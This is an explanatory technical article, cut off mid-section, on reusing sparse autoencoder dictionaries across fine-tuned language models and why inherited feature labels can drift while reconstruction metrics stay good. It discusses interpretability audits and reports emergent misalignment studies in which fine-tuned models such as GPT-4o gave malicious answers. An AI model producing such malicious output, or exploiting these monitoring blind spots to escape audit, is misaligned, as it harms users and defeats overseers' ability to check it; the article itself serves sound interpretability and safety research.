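# When a reused sparse autoencoder feature changes meaning but still reconstructs well

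## Reusing a feature dictionary on another model, and how a label can become wrong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites each internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction has a short description in words, so researchers can use the dictionary to see what the model is processing, such as whether a hostile persona is active while it writes an answer. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so people often take one made for a particular model (the source model) and apply it to a close relative (the target model), such as a version trained further on narrower data (fine-tuning). The dictionary may reconstruct the target model's internal states almost as accurately as the source model's, even though some of its descriptions no longer fit.

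### Activations, latents and concepts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Gemma 3 1B, the small open Google model that *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) examines, the list has 1,152 entries. Interpreting the entries one at a time does not work well because a single neuron tends to encode many concepts at once, as *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains.

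An SAE spreads the activation over a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The vector $f(x)$ is the long list, with about 16,000 to a million entries in Gemma Scope. Each entry belongs to one latent. For latent number $i$ the first formula comes down to

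$$f_i(x) = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's own row of the encoder. The dot product measures how far the activation points along that row. If the result is large enough, the latent fires, and the decoder adds the latent's direction (its column of $W_{dec}$) to the reconstruction, multiplied by $f_i(x)$.

The function $\sigma$ determines how large a value must be for a latent to fire, and it differs between SAE designs. A JumpReLU SAE has a separate learned threshold for each latent. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so a latent can stop firing merely because other latents now have larger values.

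Training reduces the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while limiting the number of latents that fire, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". This sparsity often produces latents that respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers, though the training objective has no term for meaning.

Much of the literature uses "feature" for both the unit in the dictionary and what that unit represents. Lieberum and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by calling the learned unit a "latent", and Peng and colleagues reserve "concept" for a quality that people can describe in words and that a text may or may not have. The two need separate names because a latent's computation is fixed, but the concept it tracks depends on the model that supplies the activations.

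### How a latent gets its label

A dictionary has too many latents for people to inspect by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens and marked which tokens it fired on and how strongly. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, then read the passages and wrote a short description of what they had in common. They put the cost at $200 per million latents.

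A latent's label depends on which passages are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the strongest activations are concise and specific, and describe those passages accurately, but miss the rest of what the latent responds to. Passages drawn evenly from weak to strong activations can lead to labels too broad to be useful. Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up latents and their labels, offers a labelling method that gives the labelling model only the top-activating texts, cut to 24 tokens around the peak.

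A label summarises a sample from one model, one collection of text and one range of firing strengths, and it can fail outside any of them. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) found such failures within a single model. Karne chose latents in Gemma 3 27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content rather than spelling or language. On the same sentences in Serbian, these latents failed to fire up to four times as often as on English rewordings. Choosing latents by their response to English and Russian inflates the gap somewhat, so four is an upper bound. The labels did not indicate this limitation. A label that fits badly on a target model may therefore have fitted badly on the source model too.

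### The usual measures of quality

Three numbers describe how well an SAE works, and studies of reuse report them as well.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) gives it as

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction. An SAE that always returned the average activation, whatever the input, would score 1.

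L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. It should be reported with FVU because using more latents makes reconstruction easier. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for SAEs, recommends comparing dictionaries across L0 values from 20 to 200.

The third measure, cross-entropy loss recovered, asks whether the model can still do its job with the reconstruction in place of the real activation. Cross-entropy loss is the standard score for how badly a model predicts the next token. The tester stops the model at one layer, swaps $x$ for $\hat{x}$, lets the computation run on and records the loss. Karvonen and colleagues define the score as

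$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

where $H_{orig}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and $H_0$ the loss when the tester replaces the activation with zeros. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses the same ratio with the signs reversed.

Suppose the untouched model has a loss of 2.0, the spliced one 2.4 and the zeroed one 10.0. Loss recovered is then $(2.4 - 10)/(2.0 - 10)$, or 95%. The score is this high because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage, but a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 is a serious loss of quality for a language model. Lieberum and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the plain increase in loss, which is 0.4 in this example.

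Karvonen and colleagues regard good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient. They give the extreme case of an unlimited dictionary with one latent for every possible activation, which would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, but nobody would learn anything from it. The limitation is even plainer for reuse because none of the three formulas includes the labels, so shuffling a dictionary's labels at random would leave every score unchanged.

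### Why people reuse a dictionary

The obvious reason to reuse a feature dictionary is that training a new one can take a lot of computing power and storage. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs in its main release, with over 30 million latents. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk and used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Few groups can repeat that for every fine-tuned model they want to examine.

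Applying one SAE to two models also lets us compare them using the same list of latents. If we trained a separate SAE on each model, the two lists would have no agreed correspondence, so we couldn't subtract one from the other. *From Weights to Features* (2026) calls the frozen SAE a "fixed coordinate system" for measuring what training does to a model.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, relied on this in a safety investigation at OpenAI. They wanted to know why GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow field such as car maintenance, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained an SAE on the model's activations over pre-training text, then applied it to the finished chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They ranked the 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation rose and selected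 1,000 candidates. They then tested these by steering, which means adding or removing a latent's decoder direction while the model runs, and found ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. They named one of the ten "toxic persona".

Neuronpedia lets visitors search more than 50 million latents and other vectors, including by the meaning of their descriptions, so researchers can reuse existing labels. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment in four open models and took labels from Neuronpedia where it had them. Other people had made these labels on a different version of each model. Vetter and colleagues used the labels to pick about 30 latents per model for steering, out of the few hundred whose activity had changed most. The labels clearly carried information, because the chosen latents induced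 misbehaviour far more often than random ones from the same pool. But a latent whose label had become wrong could have been left off the shortlist, and steering only the shortlist would not recover it.

### Three ways to reuse one

The simplest way is frozen reuse, which means feeding the target model's activations to the source model's SAE without changing the SAE. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, call this the zero-shot SAE. Wang and colleagues also used this method, as did *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, which argues that any change in a frozen SAE's output must reflect a real change in the model, because the SAE has stayed the same. This argument correctly establishes that the model changed, but it leaves open whether the latent still responds to what its label names.

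An adapted SAE starts from the source model's weights and trains further on the target model's activations. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made their SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 this way, starting from the SAEs for the pre-trained versions and continuing on conversations in which the chat models had written the replies. Latent 4,211 keeps its number after adaptation, but its encoder row and decoder direction both change. An inherited label can therefore become wrong because the latent has changed, as well as because the target model's activations differ from the source model's. Gupte and colleagues warn that good reconstruction after such training does not establish that an SAE is still as useful for interpretation.

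Both of these need activations of the same length in the two models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found a way around that for models of different sizes in the same family. They train two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication plus a constant. One map turns an activation $y$ of the larger model into an approximate activation of the smaller one, $P_\downarrow y + c_\downarrow$, and the other goes back up, $P_\uparrow x + c_\uparrow$. The training objective asks each map to predict the other model's activations on the same text, and the pair to undo each other. To use the small model's SAE on the large model, one maps down, applies the SAE and maps the reconstruction up again. Since the maps are affine, they fold into the SAE's own weights and give a new SAE for the large model:

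$$W_{enc}' = W_{enc}P_\downarrow, \qquad b_{enc}' = W_{enc}c_\downarrow + b_{enc}$$

$$W_{dec}' = P_\uparrow W_{dec}, \qquad b_{dec}' = P_\uparrow b_{dec} + c_\uparrow$$

The mapped SAE reconstructs better than chance but clearly worse than one trained on the large model. This is partly because its directions all lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the small model's activation space, so it loses whatever the large model stores outside that subspace. Chen and colleagues mainly recommend the mapped SAE as a starting point for further training. On a pair of small Pythia models, starting from it cut the computation needed to reach a high level of explained variance by 30 to 50 percent. The labels can be reused with the mapped latents, but whether they are still correct depends on how well the map aligns the two models' concepts, and the map's training objective concerns only activations.

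### What can happen to one latent

When the dictionary is frozen, the formula for $f_i(x)$ is the same on both models, but the activation that a given text produces changes. A label describes the set of texts on which the latent fires, which depends on both the model and the dictionary. Fine-tuning can leave this set unchanged, empty it, shrink it, enlarge it or replace its texts with different ones.

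In this invented example, a latent labeled "threat of real violence" fires on threatening letters and transcripts of bomb threats in the source model, a general-purpose language model. A company fine-tunes the model to write video game dialogue, and an auditor applies the frozen SAE to this fine-tuned target model. The auditor has 1,000 test passages: 100 contain a real threat, 100 contain a threat made by a character in a story, and 800 contain no threat. The table gives the number of passages on which the latent fires, first in the source model and then under four possible outcomes in the target model.

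| | Real threats (of 100) | Fictional threats (of 100) | No threat (of 800) | All firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 90 | 4 | 6 | 100 |
| Target: keeps its concept | 88 | 5 | 6 | 99 |
| Target: falls silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target: activity shift | 45 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| Target: semantic drift | 7 | 86 | 7 | 100 |

If the latent still represents the same concept, the inherited label keeps its original error rate of about one in ten.

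If the latent stops firing, its label has no firings to misdescribe, but the auditor may wrongly conclude that no threats are present. The target model may still represent threats along a direction that the old encoder row no longer detects. The choice of text can also keep a latent from firing. Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent of the latents in one large Gemma 2 SAE never fired on their 10 million tokens of web text, compared with 1 percent on a collection closer to the SAE's training data. The auditor can therefore conclude little from a latent's failure to fire until they have tested it on passages where it fired in the source model.

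In an activity shift, the latent fires more often, less often or in new places, but its label still describes what it responds to. In the table, it fires half as often, and nine in ten of the firings are still on real threats. A latent might also stop firing on the threatening words and fire at the end of the user's message instead. The auditor can still trust the label, but not an alarm threshold or a base rate carried over from the source model.

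In semantic drift, the latent fires on a different concept from the one its label names. Here it has moved to threats made by fictional characters. Relying on the label, the auditor reports a lot of real violence in a game-writing model and also misses 93 of the 100 real threats. The latent fires the same total number of times as it did in the source model, so its contribution to L0 on these passages has not changed.

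A real latent may not fit into one row. Suppose the example latent fired on 80 real threats and 80 fictional ones. Its concept would then be something like "threats, real or fictional", and its label would cover only half of that. This is semantic drift under the strict definition, though a lenient judge might accept the label as roughly right. Any count of drifted latents depends on how strict the judge is, so two studies with different standards will produce different counts for the same dictionary.

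If the latent had already fired on 86 fictional threats in the source row, before any fine-tuning, the label would have been wrong from the start and the latent would not have drifted. To tell a label that was always wrong from a latent that drifted, the auditor has to test the label on both models with the same text.

### "Feature drift" in the literature

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar term more broadly, defining "feature drift" as "systematic changes in when and how already existing features activate". This covers both activity shift and semantic drift, and would also include a latent that stops activating. The paper's main example is a set of latents from a base model's SAE that become active on harmful instructions after chat training and help produce the model's refusals. The definition applies whether those latents track the same concept in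 a new place or a new concept. The paper's measurements of how well base-model SAEs reconstruct chat-model activations are evidence about transfer, and its use of "feature drift" should not be read as a count of wrong labels.

Other papers define "drift" purely numerically. In *From Weights to Features* it is the average size of the change in a latent's value from the base model. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) uses "feature drift" for the movement of decoder directions during a model's training. Vetter and colleagues use the nearly identical term "activation shift" for the difference between a latent's mean activation in two models. Semantic drift can leave that difference at zero. If the latent in the table always fired with equal strength, its mean activation over the 1,000 passages would be the same in the source model and in the drifted case, so a ranking by activation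 shift would put it among the latents that had not changed.

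## Why reconstruction error does not show the change

Reconstruction error measures how close a sum of the dictionary's directions comes to the target model's activations. A latent's label depends on which text makes the latent contribute to that sum. Fine-tuning can change which latents fire on a given text without increasing the error.

### The error depends on the subspace, not on its coordinates

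Gupte and colleagues show this with a linear autoencoder, a simplified SAE with no threshold and no more latents than the activation has entries. Its decoder directions are the columns of a matrix $W$. They all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the encoder is the same matrix transposed:

$$z = W^\top x, \qquad \hat{x} = Wz = WW^\top x$$

The product $WW^\top$ projects $x$ onto the subspace that the columns of $W$ span. After the mean is subtracted from the activations, the mean squared error is $\mathrm{tr}[(I - WW^\top)\Sigma]$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance. $W$ therefore affects the error only through $WW^\top$.

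Now replace $W$ with $W' = WQ$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Since $QQ^\top = I$,

$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

The output is identical for every input, but the latents are now

$$z' = W'^\top x = Q^\top z$$

With two latents and a 45-degree rotation, a text that gave $z = (1, 0)$ now gives $z' = (0.71, -0.71)$. A classifier that uses both latents loses nothing because it can undo the rotation, but the first latent alone gives a weaker signal, mixed with whatever the second latent used to represent. Gupte and colleagues use this to explain why an adapted SAE can regain good reconstruction while its individual latents stay less informative.

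That derivation rotates the dictionary and keeps the model fixed, whereas frozen reuse keeps the dictionary fixed while the model changes. Suppose a text produced the activation $x = Wz$ in the source model and produces $x' = WMz$ in the target model, where $M$ is any square matrix. The frozen encoder returns $W^\top WMz = Mz$, and the decoder maps this to $WMz$, which equals $x'$. So $M$ can move a concept from one latent's direction to another's without increasing the reconstruction error.

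Fine-tuning raises the error when it moves activations out of the subspace, as a large enough change will. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, pushed the frozen SAE's FVU above 1, which is worse than returning the average activation every time. Although a high FVU is therefore good evidence that a dictionary no longer fits, a low FVU is only weak evidence that its labels still apply.

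### Sparsity limits the rotation

A real SAE can't rotate its latents freely. It has many more latents than the activation has entries, only a few of them may fire, and they fire with positive values. The 45-degree rotation above turns one firing latent into two, one of them negative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general intuition that when data are sparse in one set of coordinates, a sparsity penalty favours those coordinates over their rotations.

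The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning some weighted sum of them is zero with weights that are not all zero. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, cite the classical result that if the spark is greater than $2k$, an activation has at most one code with $k$ or fewer firing latents. If there were two such codes, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions equal to zero, which the spark rules out. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero error meets the condition, so its latents are unique apart from their order and scale.

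Trained SAEs have some reconstruction error, which leaves more room for their dictionaries and codes to differ. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves an approximate version of the uniqueness result. Two training runs must learn nearly the same dictionary and codes if the error is low, the latents that fire together point in sufficiently different directions, and they fire in varied enough combinations. In the paper's experiments, ordinary TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M agreed much less closely. After matching latents between runs, the average cosine between decoder directions was 0.81, but the sets of latents that fired overlapped by only 40 percent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights shared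 just 30 percent of their latents.

Some of this disagreement looks like rotation. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. About half of the latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a tenth in almost none. But that unstable tenth spanned much the same subspace each time, as it would if each run had learned different coordinates for it. Gerasimov and colleagues add that rotation may not explain every unstable latent.

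*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives a small example of how different pairs of latents in a sparse code can reconstruct the same direction. Take a direction $v$ and any direction $u$ perpendicular to it. Two latents with directions $\cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u$ and $\cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$ can reconstruct $v$ exactly when they fire equally, because the $u$ parts cancel. This works for every angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, and TopK training does not favor any particular one.

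*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) shows that two SAEs can both reconstruct perfectly and contain latents with identical decoder directions that never fire on the same input. Comparing an adapted SAE's decoder directions before and after training is therefore not enough to tell whether a feature has changed meaning.

The uniqueness results are less reassuring when a frozen autoencoder is reused. Because the encoder is fixed, a given activation always produces the same latents. But fine-tuning changes which texts produce that activation, and a theorem about codes does not cover that change.

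### An example with two latents

This example uses a frozen JumpReLU SAE with two latents, whose directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The encoder rows are the same two vectors. Each latent has a threshold of 0.4. It leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets values below it to zero.

In the source model, fictional violence (concept A) occurs on 1 percent of tokens and produces the activation $d_1$. Real threats (concept B) occur on 0.1 percent of tokens and produce $d_2$. The two never occur on the same token, and all other tokens produce zero. The labels "fictional violence" and "real threat" are both perfectly accurate.

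Fine-tuning then tilts A by 30 degrees towards $d_2$. A token of fictional violence now produces

$$x' = \cos 30^\circ\, d_1 + \sin 30^\circ\, d_2 \approx 0.87\,d_1 + 0.5\,d_2$$

Both values are above 0.4, so both latents fire and the decoder returns $x'$ exactly. FVU stays at 0, and loss recovered stays at 100 percent because the reconstruction the tester splices in equals the original activation.

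Of 100,000 tokens, 1,000 involve fictional violence and 100 involve real threats. The latent labelled "real threat" now fires on all 1,100, so its label is right in only 1 of 11 firings. The table compares this with two variations.

| Tilt of A | Threshold | Latents 1 and 2 on A | FVU | Firings per 100,000 tokens | "Real threat" label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source) | 0.4 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1,100 | 100 of 100 |
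| 30° | 0.4 | 0.87 and 0.5 | 0 | 2,100 | 100 of 1,100 |
| 30° | 0.6 | 0.87 and 0 | 0.23 | 1,100 | 100 of 100 |
| 90° | 0.4 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1,100 | 100 of 1,100 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the second latent does not activate on fictional violence, and its label remains perfect. But the reconstruction lacks the $0.5\,d_2$ component, so FVU rises to about 0.23. An auditor who relied on FVU would reject this dictionary, even though its labels still work, and accept the one whose label is usually wrong.

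In the 30-degree case with the lower threshold, L0 nearly doubles, from 0.011 to 0.021 firings per token. In a full-sized SAE with an L0 of 100, though, the same increase of 0.01 would be one part in ten thousand, which nobody would notice. The second latent's firing rate is much more informative, since it goes up elevenfold. In a TopK SAE that always fills its $K$ slots, L0 can't change at all.

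If A tilts by the full 90 degrees, total L0 also returns to its old value, because the first latent no longer activates and the second activates in its place.

Firing rates for each latent would reveal both of these cases, but a changed rate doesn't establish semantic drift. Gupte and colleagues work out what happens when activations merely grow in scale. If a latent's value follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and it fires whenever the value is more than $\tau$ from zero in either direction, its firing rate is

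$$p = 2\,\Phi(-\tau/s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\tau = 2$, an increase in $s$ from 1 to 1.2 raises the rate from 4.6 to 9.6 percent. The rate has doubled, though no concept has changed direction.

The two-latent example is deliberately convenient, because A tilts exactly towards the other latent's direction. If A tilted towards a direction that the dictionary didn't cover, the error would rise. In a dictionary with thousands of latents, a third latent might lie closer to the tilted direction and fire instead. How often fine-tuning changes a feature's meaning without raising the error has to be measured.

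### Averages hide rare latents

So far the reconstruction has been perfect. Even when drift damages it, the effect on FVU may be far too small to see, because FVU is an average over all tokens.

Suppose a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens and carries a share $s$ of the variance on those tokens. If the reconstruction lost this contribution entirely, and these tokens had about as much variance as any others, then

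$$\Delta\mathrm{FVU} \approx p \times s$$

For a latent that fires on 1 token in 100,000 and carries 1 percent of the variance on those tokens, the increase in FVU would be $10^{-5} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-7}$. An FVU of 0.2 would become 0.2000001.

No ordinary test could detect a shift this small. If the error varied between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the same scale, an average over a million tokens would still have a standard error of 0.0001, a thousand times the shift. Even if a thousand such latents failed together, their combined shift would only equal the standard error. This is a concern for auditors because the concepts they look for can easily be that rare in ordinary text.

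In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how many true directions an SAE can miss while still explaining most of the variance. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, the rarest of which appeared about once in 300,000 samples and the most common about once in 16. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the TopK design recovered 43 percent. The recovered directions were almost all among the most common. Rarity can't be the whole explanation for the low recovery, because the same three designs also recovered almost nothing when all the directions were equally common.

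Real activations gave a similar result. The unstable latents in the GPT-2 experiment fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, and the stable ones on 0.44 percent. When Gerasimov and colleagues deleted unstable latents from the reconstruction, the explained variance barely changed. Deleting stable latents lowered it substantially, even though they deleted four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency. Even these unstable latents fire 180 times as often as the one in the calculation above.

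FVU also averages over directions, and those with more variance count for more. Many language models have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation, often on particular tokens. Delisle and Tan found that these can put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along a single direction. If that direction's share is $w$, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{dominant} + (1 - w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{rest}$$

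An SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the total is roughly $(1-w)$ times the error on everything else. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B had a total FVU of 0.0004 but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If the rare latent's failure changed the FVU outside that direction by $10^{-7}$, it would change the total by about $10^{-10}$.

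This distortion is much smaller in some published dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the total error, and in the original Gemma Scope the two were within a few percent of each other. Anyone reusing an SAE can measure the error with the dominant direction left out, without retraining. This check is worth doing, but it still averages over tokens, so it doesn't reveal changes in rare latents.

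### Small changes in direction can cross thresholds

A high cosine similarity between the old and new activations is no more reassuring. Take a cosine of 0.96, the lowest that *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* measured after fine-tuning. If both activations have length 1, the new one is

$$x' = 0.96\,x + 0.28\,u$$

where $u$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $x$. The second coefficient comes from $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$. More than a quarter of the vector's length now points in a direction where the old activation had nothing.

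A latent with encoder row $w$ and no bias computes

$$w \cdot x' = 0.96\,(w \cdot x) + 0.28\,(w \cdot u)$$

Let $w$ have length 1 and the threshold be 0.4 again. A latent whose value was 0.35 in the source model was silent there, but it fires in the target model if $w \cdot u$ is above 0.23. Another latent, whose value was 0.45 in the source model, goes silent in the target model if its $w \cdot u$ is below −0.11. Neither latent's $w$ needs to be closely aligned with $u$ for this to happen.

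Fine-tuning changes activations more along some directions than others. At the layer where *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reported the 0.96, a single direction accounted for about a third of the variance in how activations changed. Latents whose encoder rows lie partly along such a direction will shift together on many tokens. If $u$ were random, few latents would flip, because with the 1,152 entries of a Gemma 3 1B activation, $w \cdot u$ is typically about 0.03, which moves a latent's value by less than 0.01.

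Whether a latent flips depends on its margin, which is its usual distance from the threshold. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) uses margins to predict which latents of a frozen SAE will behave differently on compressed activations. The source of the error is different there, but the effect on the encoder is the same, since an error $e$ in the activation changes a latent's value by $w \cdot e$. If that change is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$, a latent with margin $m$ crosses its threshold with probability $\Phi(-m/s)$. This is about 16 percent when the margin equals one standard deviation and 0.1 percent when it equals three. Latents that fire weakly have small margins, so they are the most likely to flip.

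Reconstruction error responds less to the same disturbance because it squares the disturbance's length. The perpendicular part has 0.28 of the activation's length, so if the SAE rebuilt everything else, the squared error would be $0.28^2$, or about 8 percent, of the activation's squared length. The error would be smaller if the dictionary's directions covered some of $u$.

Threshold crossings can change L0 when most of them go in the same direction. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise while training JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0 of 256, and in one of the noisiest settings L0 fell to 122. Among the SAEs that ended up with similar L0, however, reconstruction quality did not correspond to how consistently the same latents fired. Crossings in opposite directions can also leave L0 unchanged, as when five latents stop firing on a token and five others start.

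## How often it happens: what transfer studies have measured

Nobody appears to have counted how many feature labels become false when a sparse autoencoder is reused on another model. Most transfer studies measure reconstruction, and fewer compare which latents fire before and after fine-tuning. Together they put some limits on that number.

### The case for reuse

Some of the evidence for reuse comes from a 2024 experiment on three pairs of open models. Each pair was a base model (Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B or Gemma v1 2B) and the chat model made from it. The researchers trained one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model, at the same middle layer and on the same general text. They then applied the unchanged base model SAE to the chat model and compared it with the chat model's own (native) SAE on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens.

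| Chat model | SAE | L0 | Loss recovered | Increase in loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Native | 101 | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Reused | 126 | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Native | 27 | 95.75% | 0.43 | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Reused | 18 | 97.64% | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Native | 60 | 99.40% | 0.06 | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Reused | 219 | 25.32% | 6.99 | −1,499% |

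The two Mistral SAEs are nearly tied on loss recovered, but the native one does better in the other columns. The reused SAE leaves 39 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 31 percent for the native one, even though it activates 25 more latents per token, which should have made reconstruction easier.

For Qwen, which SAE is better depends on the measure. The reused one damages the model's predictions less and uses fewer latents, but it leaves 41 percent of the variance unexplained, against 24 percent for the native one. On Gemma v1, the reused SAE clearly fails, with an FVU of about 16, probably because the weights of the base and chat versions differ unusually widely.

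The researchers left out tokens with extremely large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. These tokens were less than 1 percent of the total. When the researchers included them, the variance that the reused SAE explained on Mistral fell from 60.9 to 32.2 percent, while loss recovered fell only to 98.4 percent.

They also tested both Mistral SAEs on replies that the chat model had written to about 50 instructions. The reused SAE recovered 97.4 percent of the loss and the native one 97.7 percent. But the chat model predicts its own replies very well, and splicing in the reused SAE still tripled its loss, from 0.16 to 0.49. The native SAE did almost as badly, so most of the increase came from using an SAE at all rather than from reusing one.

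The experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that a base model's SAE often reconstructs a chat model's activations nearly as well as one trained on the chat model. The researchers did not examine individual latents and left for future work how many stay the same, change, appear or disappear.

Lieberum and colleagues ran a similar test for Gemma Scope on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained native SAEs at three layers, using pre-training documents wrapped in the chat model's formatting. They then had the chat model write 1,024 replies and measured how well each SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations. The base model's SAEs increased the loss only slightly more than the native ones did, but the gap in FVU was larger.

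On user turns, splicing in a base SAE sometimes gave a lower loss than leaving the chat model alone. Lieberum and colleagues explain that chat training doesn't teach a model to predict what users write, so the chat model isn't necessarily good at it. Because the loss can improve when approximations replace the real activations, it is a poor guide to fidelity on that text.

They also speculated that FVU looked worse than loss because fine-tuning might mostly re-weight features the base model already had, and add a few chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, most of the change would be activity shift, but this explanation can't be tested with either metric.

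### How "reconstructs well" became "means the same"

Later papers have cited these two tests as evidence for more than they measured. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues justify using adapted SAEs partly by citing earlier results that they say show such a transfer "preserves both reconstruction quality and interpretability of learned latents". Their source is the 2024 experiment on Mistral, which measured the adapted SAE's reconstruction and sparsity. Its write-up lists the lack of an interpretability comparison as a limitation.

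Even a successful comparison would not have tested the labels. A latent is interpretable if people can describe what it responds to, and it can stay interpretable even when the correct description changes. The drifted latent in the earlier threat example is still interpretable as "threats made by fictional characters".

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Gemma Scope for a stronger claim, that the same SAE dimension usually continues to represent similar concepts after fine-tuning. Gemma Scope reports the loss and FVU figures above and speculates about re-weighting, but it does not measure which concepts the dimensions represent.

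In one study, researchers fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 7B chat model on LIMO, a set of 817 maths problems, and used one frozen SAE to compare its latents before and after. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25 percent of the total change. Setting the most-changed latents to zero quickly lowered accuracy on maths problems, while zeroing random latents had little effect. This suggests that the changed latents carry something the model needs for maths, though random latents are a weak comparison because most of them are inactive on any given problem. The result doesn't establish that each latent carries the same information as it did before fine-tuning.

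Zhang and colleagues' main result is a score that predicts how strongly fine-tuning on one subject will affect performance in others. It correlates with the actual changes at above 0.7. They compute it entirely on the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't depend on the latents keeping their concepts afterwards.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* cites the Mistral experiment as evidence of the "fragility" of a pre-trained SAE's reconstruction after fine-tuning. The Gemma v1 failure and the tokens with extreme activations give this some support, but the experiment's main finding was nearly the opposite, that SAEs usually transfer. Anyone judging work that relies on this citation should check which of the experiment's results the argument depends on.

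### Following single latents through fine-tuning

A follow-up to the Mistral experiment did compare latents one at a time. It used a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on maths problems and a Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code, with published SAEs for the original models. The researchers ran 256,000 tokens of the SAEs' training text through each original model and its fine-tuned version. From each SAE they drew about 1,000 latents that fired on between 1 token in 100,000 and 1 in 10. They then correlated each latent's values in the original and fine-tuned models over the same tokens.

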